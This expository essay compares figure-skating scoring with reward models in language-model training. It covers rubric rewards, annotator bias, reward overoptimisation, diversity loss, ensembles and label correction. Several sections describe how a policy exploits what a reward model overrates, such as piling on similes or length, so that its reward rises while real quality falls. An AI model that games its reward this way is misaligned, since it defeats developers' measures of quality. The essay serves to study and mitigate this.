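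Bučar Pajek and colleagues suspect the differences came from taste, culture and training. The rules required judges to set aside their personal idea of beauty, but listed only faults and did not clearly define artistry. Some judges also added up their own deductions incorrectly. The data come from one competition, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary.

### Programmes built around the table

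Once a table assigns points to elements, athletes can design programmes around it. Skating rules used to add 10% to the base value of any jump in the second half of a programme, when skaters are tired, so a triple Lutz there was worth 6.6 points instead of 6.0. At the 2018 Olympics, Alina Zagitova put every jump of her free skate in the second half and won gold. Critics found the programme unbalanced, but her plan was a sensible response to the rule. The ISU then limited the bonus to the last three jump elements of the free skate and the last one in the short programme.

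The 2026/27 table awards points for a "choreographic" spin and, in pairs, a choreographic lift. Previously, only a choreographic sequence earned points in this category. Slater, in *ISU 2026-27 Scale of Values in Figure Skating*, expects skaters to spread choreographic moments through their programmes instead of building toward one highlight. If they do, the new points would be enough to explain the change, so it won't show that skaters or judges have come to prefer such programmes.

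Skaters also train with tools that measure what the technical panel looks for. The Lethbridge Herald (2025) reports that a skater, Torgashev, learned from the phone app OOFSkate that he had landed a jump a quarter turn short. The app estimates the height, rotation speed and landing quality of jumps, and its developers hope to automate the technical panel's decisions.

### Rubrics as rewards

The equivalent of a points table in reward learning is a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each:

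reward = weight 1 × score 1 + weight 2 × score 2 + …

An AI judge usually supplies the scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* and *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, two 2025 methods that Li and colleagues cite, use rubrics to train policies on tasks where a program can't simply check the answer.

Some writing criteria have checkable answers, such as a word limit or a required opening sentence. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an advertising slogan that must begin with "X" and have at most 15 words. A reward model gives 8.9 to a slogan that follows the rules and 9.0 to one that breaks them, so training on this reward alone would favour the wrong slogan.

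RLMR therefore uses two models. A Bradley–Terry model, trained on 200,000 human comparisons, scores the writing. A second model turns the request into a checklist and passes a text only if it meets every item. The policy writes several texts for each request, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. RLMR subtracts a penalty from every text that fails the check, just large enough to put them all below the average:

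penalty = (n × highest failing reward + n × margin − sum of rewards) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of texts, k is the number that fail, and the margin is how far below the new average the best failing text must fall. Suppose three texts have rewards of 9, 8 and 2, the second breaks the word limit, and the margin is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4, so the rewards become 9, 4 and 2, with an average of 5. A fixed penalty of 2 would have left the second text with 6, still above the average of 5.7, so training would have encouraged it.

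For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, the results were:

| Reward used in training | Writing score | Complex instructions | Simple instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Checks only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Fixed average of both | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The writing scores came from an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts also compared outputs for 200 requests, and Liao and colleagues report a win rate of 72.75% in their summary. In the detailed results, RLMR won only 45.5% of comparisons against training on writing alone and 33.5% against the fixed average, and the rest were ties or losses. The 72.75% figure equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%, which would be fair only if all the remaining comparisons were ties.

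Scoring the checkable rules separately does not resolve disagreements about taste, because the writing model still pools everyone's comparisons into one number. The annotators also considered whether a text followed the request when they made those comparisons, so the two rewards are not fully separate.

### A reward model that gives reasons

Li and colleagues trained a storytelling reward model on screenwriters' verdicts. The model writes an analysis of two stories, covering coherence, originality, emotional engagement and how well each follows the outline and characters, then picks the better one without using a fixed rubric. Its agreement with screenwriters was 68.3%, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, two general models acting as judges.

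The new reward model also produced a better story-writing model. Li and colleagues trained two versions of the writing model in the same way, one with this reward model and one with a Bradley–Terry model. People preferred the first version's stories in 62.7% of comparisons.

But the screenwriters' data contained only verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the example analyses used to train the reward model, and later training rewarded only naming the right story. The reward model could therefore reach a screenwriter's verdict for reasons the screenwriter would reject. The policy that writes the stories also learns from a single number, without separate feedback on originality or coherence. In each group of stories, the reward model compares the others with one chosen at random, giving each of them +1 if it is better or −1 if it is worse. Developers can still read the analysis to look for mistakes.

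### Disagreement over weights

Even judges who agree on every criterion can disagree about which work is better. Suppose two judges give two stories exactly the same scores:

| | Originality | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Story S | 9 | 5 |
| Story T | 6 | 8 |

The first judge gives originality a weight of 0.7 and clarity 0.3, so S gets 7.8 and T gets 6.6. The second reverses the weights, so S gets 6.2 and T gets 7.4. With equal weights, both stories get 7.0. More careful scoring can't settle this disagreement, because the judges already give each story the same scores for originality and clarity. Different weights also accounted for about a fifth of the experts' disagreements over research proposals.

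A rubric at least makes this kind of disagreement visible. If S beat T on both criteria, every judge who valued both would prefer S, whatever their weights. A developer can therefore find the pairs whose order depends on the weights and ask judges about those. The developer can also estimate each judge's weights from that judge's choices and the scores on each criterion, or let users set their own weights. Choosing one set of weights for everyone favours some tastes over others, as pooling does, but other people can see the weights and object to them.

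A criterion's influence on the result can also differ from its written weight. If every story gets 7 or 8 for clarity while originality ranges from 2 to 9, originality will decide most comparisons even when the weights are equal. In Zitzewitz's data, skaters' base values varied about twice as much as their total grades of execution, so difficulty separated skaters more than execution did.

A weighted sum also lets a strength make up for any fault, and judges may disagree about whether it should. Skating has moved away from this. Slater writes that under the 2026/27 guidance, a fall caps a jump's grade, however good the height and rotation were. In RLMR, excellent prose can't make up for a broken rule either. Such limits make sense for a word count but are harder to defend for a matter of taste, such as a very long sentence, which some readers may count as a fault and others may like.

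### Leaving the measurable part to cameras

Skating officials want machines to take over some of the measuring. Reuters reports that the ISU has been testing six cameras around the rink that measure the rotation, height and distance of jumps and the positions in spins. The system is meant to help technical panels, who must decide within moments whether a skater completed a jump's rotation or took off from the right edge. At the 2026 Olympics, the technology company Omega gave its camera data to broadcasters but not to judges, according to Axios' *AI could help judge Olympic figure skating* (2026). The ISU said in *Balancing Tradition and Innovation* (2026) that it would use such tools to support judges the following season and might gradually make them part of formal scoring.

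A camera provides something close to ground truth for jump rotation, so disagreements between judges about it can be checked against a measurement. People still have to decide how much missing rotation counts as a fault and how many points to deduct for it.

More precise measurement can also make scoring harsher. The 2026 gymnastics World Championships in Rotterdam used a judging support system from Fujitsu. *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary* (2026), a post on a coaching blog, mentions that judges there no longer credited some body positions that had received credit just weeks earlier. The blogger assumed that the software was responsible, which may be wrong. But if cameras do catch faults that people miss, scores will fall at competitions that use them, even if the gymnasts perform equally well. The same post says that the software can't yet analyse curved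 lines of the body.

Cameras will probably help least where favouritism is worst. Zitzewitz found the largest compatriot advantage in ice dance, which puts less emphasis on jumps and so leaves more of the score to judges' opinions. Axios points out that AI could have done little to prevent the dispute over the French judge's marks in the 2026 Olympic ice dance.

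## How training enlarges errors left in the reward

A policy adapts to its reward model during training, much as skaters adapt to the points table between competitions. It produces thousands of outputs and shifts toward those that score best, so the policy tends to find whatever the reward model overrates.

### A slight liking for similes

Suppose judges compare 10,000 pairs of equally good poems, and one poem in each pair has an extra simile. If the judges don't care about similes and choose at random, the poem with the extra simile will win 5,000 times, give or take 50, and the fitted reward for a simile will typically be within 0.02 of zero. With a million pairs, it would be within 0.002. But if the judges slightly like similes and pick the poem with the extra one 53% of the time, the fitted reward is 0.12, and more comparisons only make that figure more precise.

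The judges may well tire of similes after the second or third. If the reward model was trained on few poems with more than that, it may still add 0.12 for every further simile. Ten extra similes then add 1.2, as much as a real improvement that 77% of judges would prefer, and thirty add 3.6. Adding similes is easier than writing a better poem, and the reward doesn't limit how much the policy can gain by it.

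Training can exaggerate the preference even if the policy never uses more than one extra simile. Under the usual objective, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of one output over another by exp(reward difference / τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the policy starts by writing both kinds of poem equally often, the result is:

| Penalty weight τ | Poems with the extra simile |
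|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 92% |
| 0.02 | 99.8% |

With τ = 1, the policy reproduces the judges' split exactly. With a weak penalty, it behaves as if the judges were almost unanimous.

### Judges under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same arithmetic to annotators' working conditions. They suggest that annotators who work for long periods under stress, or see a lot of disturbing material, may come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and leave advice for later. If a fraction f of judgments come from annotators in this state, and the state raises their chance of preferring a comforting answer by δ, the pooled preference rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, the pooled preference rises from 0.50 to 0.53, which again adds 0.12 to the reward difference.

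Fatigue biases everyone who works under similar conditions in the same direction, so averaging their answers doesn't remove the bias. Asking the same question again would make it look like random error, because a rested annotator might answer differently.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derived these effects from formulas and illustrative values but did not measure them. The evidence that annotators work under strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has established that strain changes which answers people prefer.

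They propose an audit that outsiders could run on any chatbot. It uses 200 prompts: 50 about trauma, 50 about loneliness, 50 neutral requests for information, and 50 borderline safety cases, such as a mention of suicide. Software would measure, for example, how often and how early an answer validates the user's feelings. If strained annotators shaped the reward, the comforting features should appear mostly in answers to distressed users, whereas general training for warmth should increase them across all four kinds of prompt.

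That comparison can't identify the cause, since a developer may deliberately train a chatbot to be gentler with distressed users. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that identifying the cause would take data on individual annotators or a controlled experiment. Their planned pilot compares three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the new comparisons in that model's preference training, so the pilot could show whether an AI judge passes on the pattern, but not whether human strain created it.

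### When more training makes the output worse

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's reward keeps rising but its real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for many human judgments, they used a large "gold" reward model as the judge. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons and optimised policies against those. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

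They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model, the same distance that the training penalty uses. For each output the policy writes, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier that output has become, and the KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if nothing has changed. Another way to move away from the starting model is to have it write n outputs and keep only the one with the highest reward. This gives a KL divergence of ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1 for the best of six or seven outputs and about 6 for the best of a thousand. For this method, the gold score followed the curve

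gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

Here α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. The formula for reinforcement learning replaces the d inside the bracket with log d. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

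Random error alone would not produce the fall. If the reward is quality plus independent error, and both follow a bell curve, the real gain is a fixed share of the apparent one:

real gain / apparent gain = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

With variances of 1 and 0.25, the share is 80%. Some of the optimisation selects for errors that happen to raise the score, but quality never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, even if the judges were unbiased.

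The experiment leaves out the judges' own biases, because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth. If the gold model scored similes too highly, a poem crammed with them would count as a success. A developer who trains a policy to write poems has the same problem, since the only people who could notice the poems getting worse may be the judges who introduced the bias.

Skipping the separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

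In a test by Raj, correcting for individual judges seemed to help. Raj used data from PRISM to train a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B with a separate reward model, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B. The uncorrected reward collapsed at KL divergences of 1.0 or more, but the version corrected with PEBS, which adjusts for each judge's offset and slope, did not. The gap in "judge reward" was 2.16, with a confidence interval that excludes zero.

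Raj describes this test in a single sentence, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. The correction may also have worked by shrinking the rewards, which would make training more cautious, since halving every reward has the same effect as doubling τ. Training on uncorrected rewards scaled to the same spread would test this. The averages wouldn't need to match, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy.

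### Why trained writing becomes more alike

Language models' creative writing often lacks variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review, describes how models return to the same ideas when asked repeatedly, and how independently trained models produce similar answers. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in AI stories to preference data rather than to the text the models first learned from.

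But much of the change can happen before preference training begins. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training. At each stage, the models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and a model from the other family measured how surprising the text was. After the models learned to imitate example answers, their stories were 9% (OLMo-2) and 25% (Zephyr) less surprising than before that stage. After preference training, they were 7% and 24% less surprising than that same starting point. However, the stories kept becoming more familiar to the family's own trained model during preference training. Predictable stories can still differ from one another, so neither measure is a direct measure of uniformity.

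The same models also judged pairs of stories. Training hardly changed how much they preferred the more predictable story. The best estimates were all below a one-percentage-point increase, and some were decreases, but the data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. The judges had worse problems. When asked which of two texts was "more creative", one judge chose a story's words in scrambled order over the story itself 87% of the time.

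Imitating examples doesn't have to reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) trained four small models on people's survey answers and computer programs. With more data, the variety of the models' output moved toward the human level, whether it had started too low or too high. The study did not include fiction, but the result suggests the early drop in the story experiment came from the particular examples, or from having too few of them, rather than from imitation itself.

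Once preference training starts, judges' taste, pooled fitting and the optimiser can each make output more uniform. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators favoured more typical text even when the answers were equally correct. A reward model that fitted those annotators perfectly would also favour typical text. Pooling and optimisation can then turn a split between judges into nearly uniform output, as they did on the invented panel.

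In the simile example, the optimiser causes most of the loss of variety, because the judges are almost evenly split and a policy trained with τ = 1 would preserve that split. If 95% of judges prefer conventional poems, even a policy trained with τ = 1 will write them 95% of the time, and the judges' taste is the main cause. A developer can investigate by retraining with a larger τ. If variety returns, the optimiser largely caused the loss.

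Another option is to reward diversity directly. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a method that multiplies each response's quality by its diversity. A poem with a quality of 6 and a diversity of 0.9 gets a reward of 5.4, while a poem with a quality of 8 and a diversity of 0.5 gets 4. But someone has to decide which differences count as diversity. Ten plain poems on ten subjects may score well on diversity and still offer nothing to a reader who likes ornate poems.

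### Limits, ensembles and fresh judgments

The simplest protection against overoptimisation is to stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point.

How far is safe depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

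√(the smaller of ln(M) and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising K by only about 2.3. They tested how the gain depends on M with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a large reward model. The pattern persisted when they added random error that changed 33.6% of the labels, which supports the view that random error is the more manageable problem. But a single model supplied all the judgments, so the experiment contained no differences of taste and no separate standard that could reveal the judge's own bias. They also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

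Limiting training reduces the effect of a bias but does not remove it, and it also prevents some real improvements. In the simile example, the policy already writes the favoured kind of poem 77% of the time at τ = 0.1.

An ensemble is a set of reward models that differ in their training data or random starting values. Suppose three of them give a poem with thirty similes rewards of 3.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The disagreement suggests that these rewards are unreliable, and a developer who uses the lowest one will discourage such poems. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, including a study by Eisenstein and colleagues, who conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the exploitation of reward models' mistakes. If all three models learned from judges who like similes, they may overrate the poem by the same amount, and their agreement would be misleading.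 Disagreement may reflect taste if each model learned from different judges, and using the lowest reward would then favour bland work.

Fresh judgments can correct some mistakes shared by every model in an ensemble. The developer trains the policy, asks judges to compare its new outputs, refits the reward model, then resumes training. Judges who liked one extra simile will probably object to thirty. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by β × d × ln(k). With β = 0.2, d = 5 and four rounds, the gain is about 1.4. They derived this formula from their reinforcement learning curve by assuming that each round behaves like the first, but did not test it.

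New comparisons correct the reward model where it is wrong about what the judges want. They don't help if the judges actually prefer the thirty similes for a reason the standard excludes, or if the annotators are still under the same strain.

### Correcting cheap labels with trusted ones

When human judgments are scarce, a developer can collect many labels from an AI judge and use a few human ones to correct them. Suppose the AI judge prefers the longer text in 60% of 100,000 pairs. People also judge 500 of these pairs, and they prefer the longer text in 52% of them, compared with 61% for the AI judge. The AI judge seems to overrate length by 9 points, so the corrected figure for all 100,000 pairs is 51%.

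This correction is right on average, but with only 500 human judgments it contains random error of its own. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore apply only part of it when human labels are few. Their method corrects each step of training rather than a percentage. The ideal share of the correction is approximately

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the AI judge's bias, n is the number of human labels, and S is the variance in the human labels' effect on training that the AI judge's labels don't predict. The formula has the same form as the multiplier for partial pooling. If B² = 0.04 and S = 1, then a is 0.67 with 50 human labels and 0.95 with 500. A third of the AI judge's bias remains in the first case and about a twentieth in the second.

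Frankel and colleagues trained reward models with human labels for 5% of the pairs and labels from AI judges of varying quality for the rest. The table shows how often each reward model matched human choices on new pairs:

| AI judge's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Earlier correction method | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
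| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (random scores) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best in every row, but the last row is puzzling because an AI judge that scores at random provides no information about quality. Frankel and colleagues explain that the method falls back on the human labels in such cases, which would account for matching 66% but not for beating it by five points. Most of their other preference tests simulated the AI judge by flipping 5–20% of the labels at random, and errors of that kind average out anyway.

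The method also treats the human labels as ground truth. If strained annotators supplied them, the correction would add the annotators' bias to labels from an AI judge that might not have shared it. On the invented panel, the correction will pull the reward toward X if the developer trusts A, B and C, and toward Z if the developer trusts D and E. The developer can't use the formula for a to make that choice, because the term B in the formula is the AI judge's distance from whomever the developer has already decided to trust.
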